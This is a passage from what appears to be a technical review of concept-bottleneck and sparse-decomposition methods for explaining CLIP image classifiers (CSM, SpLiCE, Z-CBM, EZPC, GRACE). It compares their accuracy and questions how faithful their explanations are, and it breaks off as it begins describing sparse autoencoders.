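
Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − Σⱼ βᵢⱼwⱼ‖²

where the inner sum is the best reconstruction of image i from all the words chosen so far. Their algorithm skips any word that is a combination of words already on the list, and stops when no others remain. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the CUB birds, its lists gave higher accuracy than random picks or k-means clustering, most clearly when the lists were short. Accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts. Their comparison did not include the variance rule, so it doesn't show how much the more careful calculation gains.

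### Stage two: a learned mask

Stage one uses no class labels, so its 1,000 words reflect the images and not the task. Stage two brings in the labels. Let c be the list of 1,000 activations for an image. Each word receives a number mᵢ, which the sigmoid function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier Ψ predicts the class from the rescaled activations:

ŷ = Ψ(σ(m) ⊙ c)

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each activation by its own σ(mᵢ), which controls how strongly that word contributes. Training adjusts m and Ψ together to minimise the classification error plus a penalty λΩ(Ψ) on the classifier's complexity. Shang and colleagues then rank the words by their mask values, keep the top ones, discard the mask and train a new linear classifier on the remaining activations.

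They keep two words per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. To choose this number, they measured accuracy as the list grew. Accuracy rose by more than 20% when the list went from 0.1 to 0.2 words per class. The gains slowed at about 0.6 words per class on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100, and accuracy levelled off at around two on both.

A word's mask value is a rough measure of its importance. The word affects the prediction only through the product of its mask value and its weights in Ψ, so halving the mask value and doubling the weights leaves the prediction unchanged. Only the penalty on Ψ favours one combination over another, so the ranking of words can depend on the penalty's strength and the starting values as well as on each word's usefulness.

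### Accuracy against other lists

Shang and colleagues compared CSM with an equal number of random words from the same vocabulary, with concepts people had identified as important for the LAD images, and with concepts linked to the class names in ConceptNet. They computed the activations for all the lists with the same CLIP model. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its second column follows from the two-per-class rule and applies to the random and CSM lists.

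| Images | Words | Random | Human-chosen | ConceptNet | CSM | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 72.1 | – | 87.0 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 83.2 | – | 84.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| Animals | 100 | 88.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Electronics | 100 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| Food | 100 | 70.7 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| Hairstyles | 60 | 24.8 | 21.5 | 12.7 | 40.8 | 51.8 |
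| Vehicles | 100 | 81.0 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| Mean | | 71.9 | – | 78.0 | 84.3 | 87.2 |

CSM had the best list on six of the seven datasets and averaged 2.9 points less than the linear probe. But on CIFAR-100 it beat random words by only 1.9 points, so accuracy there is hardly evidence that the selection found anything special. The lead over random words fell as the lists got longer, from 25 points with 20 words to 16 with 60, between 9 and 14 with 100, and 1.9 with 200. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so these figures don't isolate the effect of list length, but there is good reason to expect the lead to shrink as lists grow.

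Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that leakage can be complete even when a list has far fewer concepts than the embedding has dimensions. If the images of one dataset occupy only m dimensions of the embedding space, then m random directions are enough to recover each embedding exactly. They confirmed the trend on CIFAR-100 with a smaller CLIP model, where accuracy rose as they added random directions, and bottlenecks with named concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which ranks concepts by their average positive activation, also reports that random subsets can catch up with ranked ones on the bird photographs as the vocabulary grows.

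The hairstyles are better evidence that the selection helps, because the 60 selected words reached 40.8% while 60 random words reached 24.8%. Without the hairstyles, CSM's average lead over ConceptNet falls from 6.2 to 2.6 points. ConceptNet's hairstyle list scored below even the random words, perhaps because an everyday knowledge base covers unusual haircuts as poorly as it covers rare birds.

Shang and colleagues were surprised that the human-chosen concepts did poorly, and took this as a sign that CLIP and people reason differently. The length of the lists may be a simpler explanation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018) wrote a separate list of attributes for each of the five parts of LAD, the dataset they created in *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning*. If these are the human-chosen lists in the comparison, they had the following sizes.

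| Images | Human-written attributes | CSM words | CSM's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 123 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Vehicles | 81 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Electronics | 75 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Food ("fruits" in LAD) | 58 | 100 | 7.7 |
| Hairstyles | 22 | 60 | 19.3 |

CSM's lead grows as the human list gets shorter relative to CSM's. Some attributes on the human list also can't be seen or are a matter of taste, such as whether an animal is nocturnal or a hairstyle feels elegant. When Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the 359 attributes, accuracy was below 50% for 28 of them. The comparison supports only the claim that classifiers do better with longer, more visual lists. Showing a difference in reasoning would require lists of equal length that contain only visible properties.

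### High variance is not influence

The main weakness of stage one is the one that the "indoors" example illustrated: variance takes no account of the class texts. Its formula for a word's activation is

Var(w · f) = wᵀΣw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the image embeddings, which records how their entries vary together. If w could be any vector of length 1, then repeatedly taking the direction of highest variance and removing it would be principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data. Stage one does much the same with the choice restricted to word vectors. It finds words that summarise how CLIP encodes a set of images, which is useful to know but is a different matter from how CLIP chooses a class. In the worked example, zero-shot CLIP's choice between two classes with the text embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would depend entirely on "grass", but the variance rule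 picks "dog" first.

Real networks can show a similar mismatch. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. It learned both perfectly, and its final layer used them in the same way, but the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the complex one for about 5%. A variance filter would have ranked the simple property far above the complex one. The network was much simpler than CLIP and its data were artificial, but the paper reports similar biases in other kinds of network.

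Ranking by variance particularly disadvantages rare concepts. If a concept raises its activation by an amount g in a share p of the images and has no effect in the rest, the variance is p(1 − p)g². This is 0.25g² for a concept in half of the images and about 0.01g² for a watermark in one image out of a hundred. To rank equally, the watermark would have to raise its activation five times as much, even if it determined the prediction in every image where it appeared. The way networks learn can add to this disadvantage. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports experiments in which features that were rarer in the training data explained less of the variance than common features of equal difficulty, although the network had learned all of them perfectly.

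Stage two corrects some of this because it uses labels, so it can drop a word whose score varies a lot but doesn't help. However, it cannot bring back a word that stage one rejected.

A more direct approach is to erase a concept and see whether the prediction changes. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this for zero-shot CLIP and two ordinary image classifiers in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the predicted class, because removing a single concept is often not enough. For some pictures of ships, the prediction changed only after they erased both "bay" and "countryside" ("countryside" had a negative activation). Stage one of CSM already erases a word from every image, but only to keep out synonyms. Passing the altered embeddings to zero-shot CLIP and counting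 the changed predictions would give a rough test of the word's influence, since erasing a word also weakens others that overlap with it.

### Words that repeat the class name

Shang and colleagues list the five selected words with the highest variance for each dataset. For CIFAR-10 they are "fishing boat", "horseback", "frog", "airplane" and "yacht". Frog and airplane are two of the ten classes, and the other three words relate to the ship and horse classes. The words for the animal images are "shepherd dog", "pelican", "leopard", "American bison" and "mermaid", and those for electronics include "refrigerator" and "monitor". The hairstyle list is more varied, with "pile", "braid", "ponytail", "hijab" and "barber".

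Shang and colleagues rightly see these words as a sign that the method finds distinctions people understand. But saying that a picture was classified as a frog because of a high activation for "frog" gives the user no reason beyond the prediction itself. It doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or the pond made the difference. "Mermaid" is odd for a different reason, because photographs of animals presumably contain no mermaids. Its activation may reflect tails or water, or something the vocabulary has no word for.

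Class names also help to explain the high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zero-shot CLIP, which uses only the class names, reached 95.6% there in tests by Gong and colleagues with the same type of encoder, compared with 97.1% for CSM. A list that contains the class names or close substitutes can therefore reach most of CSM's accuracy with those words alone. Oikarinen and colleagues deleted phrases that were too similar to a class name, and CSM could do the same before stage one. Its accuracy would then be a fairer measure of how well the other words describe the classes.

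### Few labels, corrected errors and the user study

CSM was more accurate than the linear probe when there were only a few labelled images per class, but slightly less accurate when there were many. Shang and colleagues attribute the advantage with few images to the concepts, which direct the classifier towards the relevant information. They argue that the advantage can't come from outside knowledge, because CSM uses none.

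A classifier with fewer inputs is also less likely to overfit a small sample, whatever the inputs mean. On CIFAR-10, the probe fits 768 weights per class and CSM fits 20. The experiment compared CSM only with the probe, so it can't separate the two explanations. Comparing CSM with a classifier that uses 20 random words could separate them. The advantage isn't specific to concepts that the model selects, since LaBo, which uses phrases from GPT-3, also beat the probe with one image per class. For a fair test, the mask in stage two must also be trained on only the few labelled images. If it were trained on the full set, the choice of words would depend on labels that the probe never had.

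Shang and colleagues also show how a user can correct a mistake. The classifier labelled a picture of a bear as a dog, and the three strongest concepts were "furry", "domestic" and "brown". A bear is furry and may well be brown, so "domestic" probably caused the error. Setting its activation to zero or a negative value changed the prediction to bear. As with the interventions of Koh and colleagues, this shows that the prediction depended on the "domestic" activation, but not that the activation measured domesticity. Zero is also a doubtful value for "not domestic" if the activations are plain dot products, because CLIP gives clearly positive scores to images that lack a property. The average activation for wild animals would be more realistic.

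Their other example, a boat, comes with the concepts with the highest activations ("sea", "sailing" and "motor") and the lowest ("building", "cart" and "minibike"). As the invented husky example showed, the concept with the highest activation in an image can favour the other class. CSM's final layer is linear, so users can multiply each activation by its weight and report each concept's exact contribution instead of its activation.

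In the user study, 20 people answered ten questions on each of three tasks, using pictures of animals and vehicles:

- In the image-to-concept task, they saw an image and four concepts, one of them from the image's five highest activations, and chose the most prominent.
- In the concept-to-image task, they saw the five strongest concepts and chose the matching image from four, one of which was a decoy from the same class.
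- In the debugging task, they saw a misclassified image with its top four concepts and picked the one most likely to be wrong. The researchers then set it to zero and checked whether the prediction became correct.

The table gives the success rates in percent for the full method, for versions that leave out one stage, and for random concepts.

| Task | Random concepts | Without stage one | Without stage two | Full CSM |
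|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to concept | 29.5 | 51.5 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Concept to image | 32.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Debugging | 8.0 | 26.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 |

Guessing would give 25% on the first two tasks, so people could clearly connect the selected words with the pictures. Stage one matters a good deal, since leaving it out lowered scores by 18 points on the first task and 11 on the second. The smaller differences are less certain, because each figure is based on 200 answers and a difference of 6.5 points between two such figures could easily be chance.

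The two matching tasks test whether a word with a high activation fits the image, not whether it explains the classifier's decision. A class name passes easily, since anyone can match "leopard" to a photograph of a leopard. The debugging task comes closer to testing an explanation because the classifier has to respond to the change, and people fixed 33% of the errors. But a misclassified image is often a near miss, so removing any strong concept might correct it. The study did not compare people's choices with zeroing one of the same four concepts at random, so it is hard to say how much of the 33% was due to people's judgement.

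### Human words and a new classifier

The claim that CSM involves no human priors is true only in the narrow sense that nobody wrote a word list for the task. People still supplied every word. More than 33,000 workers, 93% of them in the United States, contributed to *Visual Genome*, which used photographs from the sharing site Flickr. Checkers removed vague or subjective descriptions. The vocabulary therefore consists of things these workers thought worth mentioning about these photographs. CLIP's activations determine which words are kept, but the candidates don't include textures with no common name or spatial relationships, which Shang and colleagues removed at the start.

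Later methods can reintroduce human expectations at other stages. Gong and colleagues ask a language model to score candidate concepts before their selection step, and tell it to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help tell classes apart and are free of shortcuts such as the background. This produces explanations that people find sensible. It would also remove "snow" from the explanation of a husky classifier that depends on snow, even though a user would need to know about that dependence.

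*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which shares its first author with CSM, takes the opposite approach to gaps in the vocabulary. It starts with a list of named concepts, keeps their classifier fixed, and trains extra unnamed vectors to cover what the list is missing. It also rescales every concept's activations to a standard deviation of 1. This speeds up training, but the variance rule could not then rank the concepts, because they would all have the same variance.

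CSM's explanations describe only its own final classifier, which, like that of any retrained bottleneck, differs from zero-shot CLIP. On CIFAR-100 with the ViT-L/14 encoder, Radford and colleagues reported 77.9% accuracy for zero-shot CLIP, while CSM reached 85.1%. The two therefore disagree on at least 7.2% of the test images. The linear probe is more similar to CSM's classifier because it also learns from labels. But Shang and colleagues compare CSM with the probe only on accuracy, and two classifiers can have similar accuracy while making different mistakes.

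A selected vocabulary can stay closer to the original model. Gong and colleagues rebuild each image embedding as a weighted sum of the selected words and compare the result with CLIP's own class texts. Without training on labels, this method scored 78.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.3% for the original embeddings. Another option, used in *AnyBottle* (2026), is to choose how many concepts to keep based on the accuracy of a reference classifier.

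## Decomposing each prediction into a weighted sum of words

CSM chooses one list of words for a whole dataset and trains a new classifier on it. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, chooses words for each image separately and requires no training. It rebuilds the image embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings and compares the result with the class texts that zero-shot CLIP uses, so each class score splits into contributions from individual words, as in the husky example. The explanation applies to CLIP only if the rebuilt embedding behaves like the original, which is mostly true for broad categories but often not for fine-grained ones.

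### The word list and the gap between images and text

The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million image-text pairs. After filtering out unsafe material, Bhalla and colleagues kept the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases. They pruned the list so that no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any phrase whose embedding was that close to the average of its two words' embeddings. A limit of 0.9 can still leave many near-synonyms in the list. The source of the captions seems to matter little, because a list of 10,000 words from COCO, a smaller set of captioned photographs, gave almost the same results on CIFAR-100. A list written by a language model did significantly worse.

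Fitting these words directly to an image embedding fails because CLIP puts images and texts in different regions of the shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. In COCO, two images have an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, and so do two captions, but an image and a caption average close to zero. Image and text embeddings therefore occupy separate cones. Adding word embeddings with positive weights gives another vector in the text cone, so no such sum can match an image embedding. The gap can persist after training because the contrastive objective only requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones.

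To close the gap, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then rescales the results to length 1. This makes the average similarities within and between the two types zero. Bhalla and colleagues checked what the subtraction removes by decomposing the average image embedding. The top words included "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general. But this average came from COCO, which contains everyday photographs. Subtracting it from satellite images or x-rays would leave whatever distinguishes those images from everyday photographs, and words for those differences could appear in every explanation.

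*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives another reason for centring the word embeddings. CLIP's text embeddings share a large common component, which would dominate the fit without centring and hide the differences between words.

### The fit

Let z be the centred image embedding, C the matrix whose columns are the centred word directions c₁, c₂, …, and w the list of weights. Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest number of words whose weighted sum reaches a chosen cosine similarity with z. Trying every combination of 15,000 words would take far too long, so it solves an easier problem:

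minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + …), with every weight at least 0

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Statisticians call this type of fit the lasso. A word gets a positive weight only if its dot product with the part of z not explained by the other words exceeds λ. Bhalla and colleagues mostly set λ between 0.2 and 0.3, which leaves 5 to 20 words per image, and they recommend about 10 to 30 words in practice. For images of curly-coated retrievers, the words with the largest average weights were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

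These weights describe the image and not the prediction, because the fit doesn't involve the class texts. To explain a class score, the user has to convert the sum back into an ordinary CLIP embedding by adding the average image μ and rescaling to length 1. If L is the length before rescaling, the score for a class text t is

(μ · t + w₁(c₁ · t) + w₂(c₂ · t) + …) / L

The term μ · t is the same for every image but can differ between classes, so it may give "husky" a higher score than "wolf" before any word's contribution is added. Because it doesn't belong to any word, a complete explanation should list it separately.

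### Why the weights cannot be negative

An invented two-dimensional example shows what negative weights would do. A photograph of a terrier on a sofa has the embedding (1, 0). The word directions are (0.8, 0.6) for "terrier", (0, 1) for "grass" and (0.8, −0.6) for "sofa". The "terrier" direction points partly towards "grass" because captions often mention the two together. The table shows the best fits without the penalty.

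| Words available | Negative weights allowed? | Best fit | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier, grass | Yes | 1.25 terrier − 0.75 grass | 1.00 |
| Terrier, grass | No | 0.80 terrier | 0.80 |
| Terrier, grass, sofa | No | 0.625 terrier + 0.625 sofa | 1.00 |

The first fit is perfect, but it explains the picture partly with "grass", and there is no grass in the picture. The negative weight on "grass" only corrects for the lean toward grass in "terrier". When negative weights are not allowed and the vocabulary is larger, the fit uses "sofa" instead.

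Subtracting a word doesn't produce its opposite. Bhalla and colleagues compared 71 words with their antonyms. If CLIP placed antonyms in opposite directions, their cosine similarity would be −1, but it averaged 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. Words were even more similar to their negated forms, such as "not" followed by the word, with an average of 0.61 after centring. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly, but the chosen words matched human captions less well, because many of the words with negative weights named things that weren't in the picture. Even without negative weights, a word can lower a class's score if its embedding points away from that of the class text.

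In the same example, 1.25 sofa plus 0.75 grass also rebuilds the image exactly, but it leaves out the terrier. Both solutions use two words, so counting words couldn't distinguish them. The penalty is lower for terrier and sofa because their weights total 1.25 instead of 2.00. With λ = 0.2, both weights shrink to 0.47. The sum is then too short but still points in the right direction, so SpLiCE rescales it afterwards.

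Real vocabularies contain many such near-ties. Kamiya and colleagues used SpLiCE to decompose class texts before and after a training procedure that learns the prompt as a set of free vectors. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words stayed in the top ten after training. For a class of satellite images called "annual crop land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Kamiya and colleagues caution that some of the change may come from correlated words replacing one another in the fit rather than from the training. One way to check an explanation is to delete its top word from the vocabulary and repeat the fit. The explanation is fairly stable if a synonym takes over, but the original word deserves less trust if an unrelated word does.

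### When a sum of words can work

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that together guarantee a sparse decomposition:

1. Each image or text contains only a few of all possible concepts.
2. CLIP's embeddings capture those concepts and ignore everything else, such as camera angle, lighting or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embeddings are linear in the concepts, so the embedding of a mixture is the weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts.
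4. The two encoders are aligned, so the same content gets the same embedding as an image and as a text.

In the proof, the second and third conditions make the image embedding a weighted sum of image-side concept vectors, the first keeps the sum short, and the fourth lets text-side vectors replace the image-side ones. The last step requires a fifth condition, stated only in the appendix, that the vector for a concept equals the embedding of the word for it. This is doubtful for a word like "crane", whose single embedding has to represent both the bird and the machine.

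Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. The modality gap violates the fourth, and centring corrects for the gap only on average. They consider linearity the most critical condition and tested it with the pasted image pairs, which gave a cosine similarity of 0.76 on ImageNet. Two other image collections gave 0.75 and 0.76. In pairs of captions, the first had more influence than the second, with average weights of 0.59 and 0.47.

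This is a mild test because the two pictures stay separate in the combined image. Matching properties to objects within a single scene is harder. For example, a red car beside a blue house and a blue car beside a red house would be described by the same four words, and a sum of words cannot record which colour belongs to which object.

### What the rebuilt embedding keeps and loses

With 20 to 35 words per image, zero-shot accuracy falls only slightly on three of the four collections in the table.

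| Images | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech101) | 90% | 86% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 67% | 66% |
| Ten kinds of object (STL10) | 96% | 96% |
| Everyday objects (VOC 2007) | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words, SpLiCE matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR-100. But CLIP's embedding has only 512 entries, so an explanation of that length is no simpler than the embedding.

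The rebuilt embedding is much less similar to the original than one would expect from these accuracies. Bhalla and colleagues repeated the fits with 15,000 random vectors in place of the words. The random vectors often achieved about the same cosine similarity to the original, but much lower zero-shot accuracy. They conclude that the words capture the meaning in a CLIP embedding and that the rest is mostly non-semantic noise, which violates their second condition.

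The comparison with random vectors is good evidence that the words capture something useful for classification, but it doesn't show that the rest is noise. Zero-shot CLIP's choice depends only on how the image embedding lines up with the differences between class text embeddings. Ten classes have at most nine independent differences, so a reconstruction can miss most of a 512-dimensional embedding and still match it along those nine directions. The missing part is then irrelevant to these ten classes but could matter for others. SpLiCE's own output also doesn't separate meaning from noise cleanly. Bhalla and colleagues count camera orientation and lighting as non-semantic, yet their decompositions include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

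SpLiCE does far worse on ImageNet, where lost information is more likely to matter because there are 1,000 classes to tell apart. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) measured an accuracy of 42.9%, compared with 61.9% for the CLIP model they decomposed. The rebuilt embeddings preserved only 51.3% of CLIP's predictions, so the missing part must include information that CLIP uses to distinguish these classes. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many animal species in ImageNet that one or two common words can't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly, but a class name is a poor explanation of why CLIP chose that class, which was also a problem with the class names that CSM selected.

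*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to the fixed word list. The researchers prove that if a vocabulary cannot express the true concepts behind a set of embeddings, the reconstruction error has a lower bound that grows with the mismatch. However, the theorem allows any weights, including negative ones. If the 15,000 word vectors span all 512 dimensions, as they almost certainly do, the mismatch and the bound are both zero. SpLiCE's losses are therefore more likely to come from using so few words and only positive weights.

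In a more relevant experiment, Zhao and colleagues learned concept directions from the images instead of taking them from words. They got much closer reconstructions than SpLiCE with a similar number of concepts. The part that SpLiCE misses therefore has a regular structure that a modest number of directions can capture, so it is unlikely to be pure noise. Some of that structure may still be camera angle and lighting, and the learned directions don't come with names.

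### Zero-shot CBM: millions of phrases

A larger vocabulary might help if one- and two-word entries are too coarse. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) collects about 5 million noun phrases from image captions. Its method, Z-CBM, needs no training on the task. For each image, it retrieves the 2,048 phrases with the highest cosine similarity, fits weights to them with the lasso, and compares the weighted sum with the class texts.

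On ImageNet it reached 62.7%, slightly above the 61.9% of the CLIP model it explains. The same procedure scored 59.2% with the GPT-3 list that Oikarinen and colleagues wrote for ImageNet, so phrases from captions worked better than phrases written for the task. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the gain over CLIP comes from a smaller modality gap, since the rebuilt embedding consists of text. The gain disappeared with the two most accurate encoders they tested. A method that is more accurate than the original model has also changed some of its predictions, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the explanation is better.

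Its explanations are longer and harder to read than SpLiCE's. Yamaguchi and colleagues set the penalty so that more than a tenth of the retrieved phrases, over 200 per image, had a nonzero weight. They also allow negative weights. For a picture of a West Highland white terrier, the phrase with the largest weight by magnitude was "maltese dog terrier", and its weight was negative. A negative weight may only correct for overlap between other phrases, as the terrier and grass example shows, so this one does not necessarily mean that CLIP classified the dog as not a Maltese.

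### EZPC: learning the directions

SpLiCE and Z-CBM keep the word directions fixed and solve a new optimization problem for every image. EZPC (Ozdemir et al., CVPR 2026) instead adjusts the directions once, then computes each image's activations with a single matrix multiplication.

Let v be the image embedding, t a class text's embedding and a₁, a₂, … the learned concept directions. The score for the class is

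(v · a₁)(t · a₁) + (v · a₂)(t · a₂) + …

Each term is the contribution of one concept. It is large when both the image and the class name activate the concept strongly.

The directions start out as the text embeddings of the concept phrases, and the method fails if they are left that way. CLIP's text embeddings have a large component in common, so thousands of terms repeat nearly the same product, which varies between classes only with the class text's share of that component. The classifier therefore picks the class with the largest share for every image. This probably explains why Ozdemir and colleagues got 1.3% accuracy with the raw directions on the 80 training classes, the same as a classifier that always gives one answer.

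Training changes the directions and leaves CLIP alone. It minimises the sum of two losses:

total loss = matching loss + λ × reconstruction loss

The matching loss is the average squared difference between the entries of each learned direction and those of its original phrase, so it keeps the directions close to their names. The reconstruction loss measures how far apart EZPC's and CLIP's class scores are after both are converted into probabilities. λ sets the balance between the two losses and is unrelated to the λ in SpLiCE.

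Ozdemir and colleagues train on 80% of the classes in a dataset, then test the model with all the classes as options. They report the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the training classes and the held-out classes, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either accuracy is low. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rises from 0.358 at λ = 0.01 to 0.682 at λ = 1 and 0.695 at λ = 10, compared with 0.693 both for CLIP and for training with the reconstruction loss alone.

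The explanations get worse as λ rises. Ozdemir and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. At λ = 1, the top concepts are "a vibrant blue color", "a blue body" and "a small songbird". At λ = 100, "a whiptail lizard" comes first and "a radiator cap" fourth. They use λ = 1 for most datasets, which lowers accuracy by about one point here.

Both explanations add up exactly to their model's score, and both models are about as accurate as CLIP, yet the explanations give different reasons for the same prediction. This is possible because swapping the directions for "feathers" and "radiator cap" would exchange the two words' contributions without changing any class score. The reconstruction loss would also stay the same, so only the starting point and the matching loss connect a direction to its name. Ozdemir and colleagues call their explanations faithful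 by construction, but the construction guarantees the arithmetic behind EZPC's own score, not that each direction matches its name.

### Accuracy and speed compared

The table gives the harmonic means Ozdemir and colleagues report for all the methods, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Images | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.365 | 0.270 |
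| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.189 | 0.070 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.282 |

SpLiCE performs much worse than CLIP on every dataset and nearly fails on the birds, presumably because its list of common caption words has few terms that distinguish species. Its result on the full ImageNet is worse than the one Peirone and colleagues obtained with a different encoder, but both show a large loss. Z-CBM's figures conflict with its own paper, in which it slightly outperformed CLIP on ImageNet. Yamaguchi and colleagues used other encoders, and their penalty setting may not suit the encoder used here.

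EZPC had advantages over the other two methods. It trained on labelled classes from each dataset with CLIP's scores as the target, and its vocabulary came from GPT-3's descriptions of the class names. It also uses every concept for every image, while SpLiCE uses a few dozen at most. The comparison shows how much accuracy is lost with a short explanation from a general vocabulary, but not which method's words describe CLIP better. EZPC's training still carries over to other images. After training on the ImageNet subset, it scored 0.515 on a test that combined those classes with the bird species, compared with 0.526 for CLIP.

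EZPC's accuracy doesn't depend much on which concepts are in the list. With a random 1,000 of the 4,751 phrases, the harmonic mean on the ImageNet subset was still 0.672, and with 250 it was 0.558. Because the directions can move during training, a missing phrase has little effect on accuracy, but accuracy is therefore also weak evidence about the phrases themselves.

EZPC is also the fastest of the three. On one graphics processor, CLIP took 5.8 milliseconds per image and EZPC took 5.9, compared with 339 for SpLiCE and 542 for Z-CBM. The size of the gap is uncertain. SpLiCE's decomposition step took only 4.5 milliseconds, so most of the 339 must come from other parts of the pipeline, and Yamaguchi and colleagues measured about 55 milliseconds for Z-CBM on different hardware. The extra speed would help in explaining millions of images but would make little difference in an audit of a few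 hundred.

### The vocabulary and the hammock

EZPC has the usual limits of a predefined concept set, because GPT-3 wrote its phrases from the class names. Some of these phrases describe things that a photograph can't show. For example, one of the ten strongest concepts for the indigo bunting at λ = 1 was "a loud, cuckoo-like call".

The scoring formula suggests how "hammock" could be among the top concepts for "sea" when the picture contains no hammock. As an invented example, suppose the image activates "hammock" at 0.1 and the class name "sea" activates it at 0.4, while the corresponding activations for "waves" are 0.2 and 0.15. "Hammock" then contributes 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and "waves" only 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, although the picture shows waves. Ozdemir and colleagues also attribute such concepts to associations with the class. The class-side activation is the same for every image, so a concept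 strongly associated with the word "sea" can rank high on very little visual evidence. Reporting the two activations separately would show whether a concept came mainly from the picture or from the class name.

If the word "hammock" contributes 0.04 to the score, deleting it would make the explanation more plausible but less complete. SpLiCE is less prone to this problem because its weights depend only on the image.

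### Whether the learned directions still match their names

Training moves the directions a long way. On the ImageNet subset, a learned direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with the phrase it is named after, ranging from 0.56 to 0.82 across concepts. Two different phrases in the original vocabulary have an average similarity of 0.69, so a learned direction is typically less similar to its own phrase than two phrases are to each other. Ozdemir and colleagues, however, take the learned directions' similarity to their phrases as evidence that the directions keep their meaning.

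The alignment score of 0.65 is weak evidence that EZPC's directions match their names. If phrases have an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with one another, the average of all the phrases has a similarity of about √0.69, or 0.83, with each of them. Replacing every direction with this average would therefore give a better alignment score than EZPC's, even though the directions would all be identical and their names meaningless.

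This doesn't show that EZPC's names are wrong. Most of what the phrases share is a general component unrelated to any particular concept. If training mainly changed that component, a direction could end up with a low cosine similarity to its phrase and still keep the part that distinguishes "feathers" from "snow". However, the learned directions are slightly more alike than the phrases were, with an average similarity of 0.75. Such averages can't show whether the names are right. A better check would subtract the average from both sets, compare each learned direction with all 4,751 phrases, and count how often the closest phrase is its own.

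Ozdemir and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the names. The nine images with the highest activation for "large wings" all show birds, and those for "a red background" contain a lot of red. They also computed activations for separate patches of indigo bunting photographs. The patch with the highest activation for "a blue-gray body" was on the bird in 96.7% of the images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This test covers one species and two concepts that the researchers chose by hand. A direction that represented only "blue" or "bird" could also pass it.

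GRACE, proposed by Peirone and colleagues, limits how far the word directions can drift by rotating them all together. The rotation brings them closer to the images but keeps the angle between any two words unchanged, so individual words cannot swap directions as they can in EZPC. A small network then sets each word's weight. Training pushes each rebuilt embedding to be closest to its own original and similar images to stay similar, but doesn't require an exact copy. On ImageNet, GRACE preserved 60.2% of CLIP's predictions, compared with 51.3% for SpLiCE, and its accuracy was 48.0%, 14 points below CLIP's. Some of its words are puzzling, such as "Casio g", from a brand of watches, which is among the main words for oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues note that the phrase often appears for devices with digital displays, so it may reflect a real association in CLIP, but the network that sets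 the weights could also have introduced it.

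## Finding concepts without a word list and naming them afterwards

SpLiCE, Z-CBM and EZPC all start from words, so their explanations can contain only things that someone has already put into words. Image models also encode things that hardly anyone would list. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examined DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and found one feature that responds to the shadows of dogs and another that responds to barbers but not to their customers. To find such features, a method has to learn concept directions from the embeddings alone and look for names afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder.

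### How a sparse autoencoder works

The network has two layers. The encoder turns an embedding a into a list of activations h₁, h₂, …, one for each unit:

h = ReLU(Wa + b)

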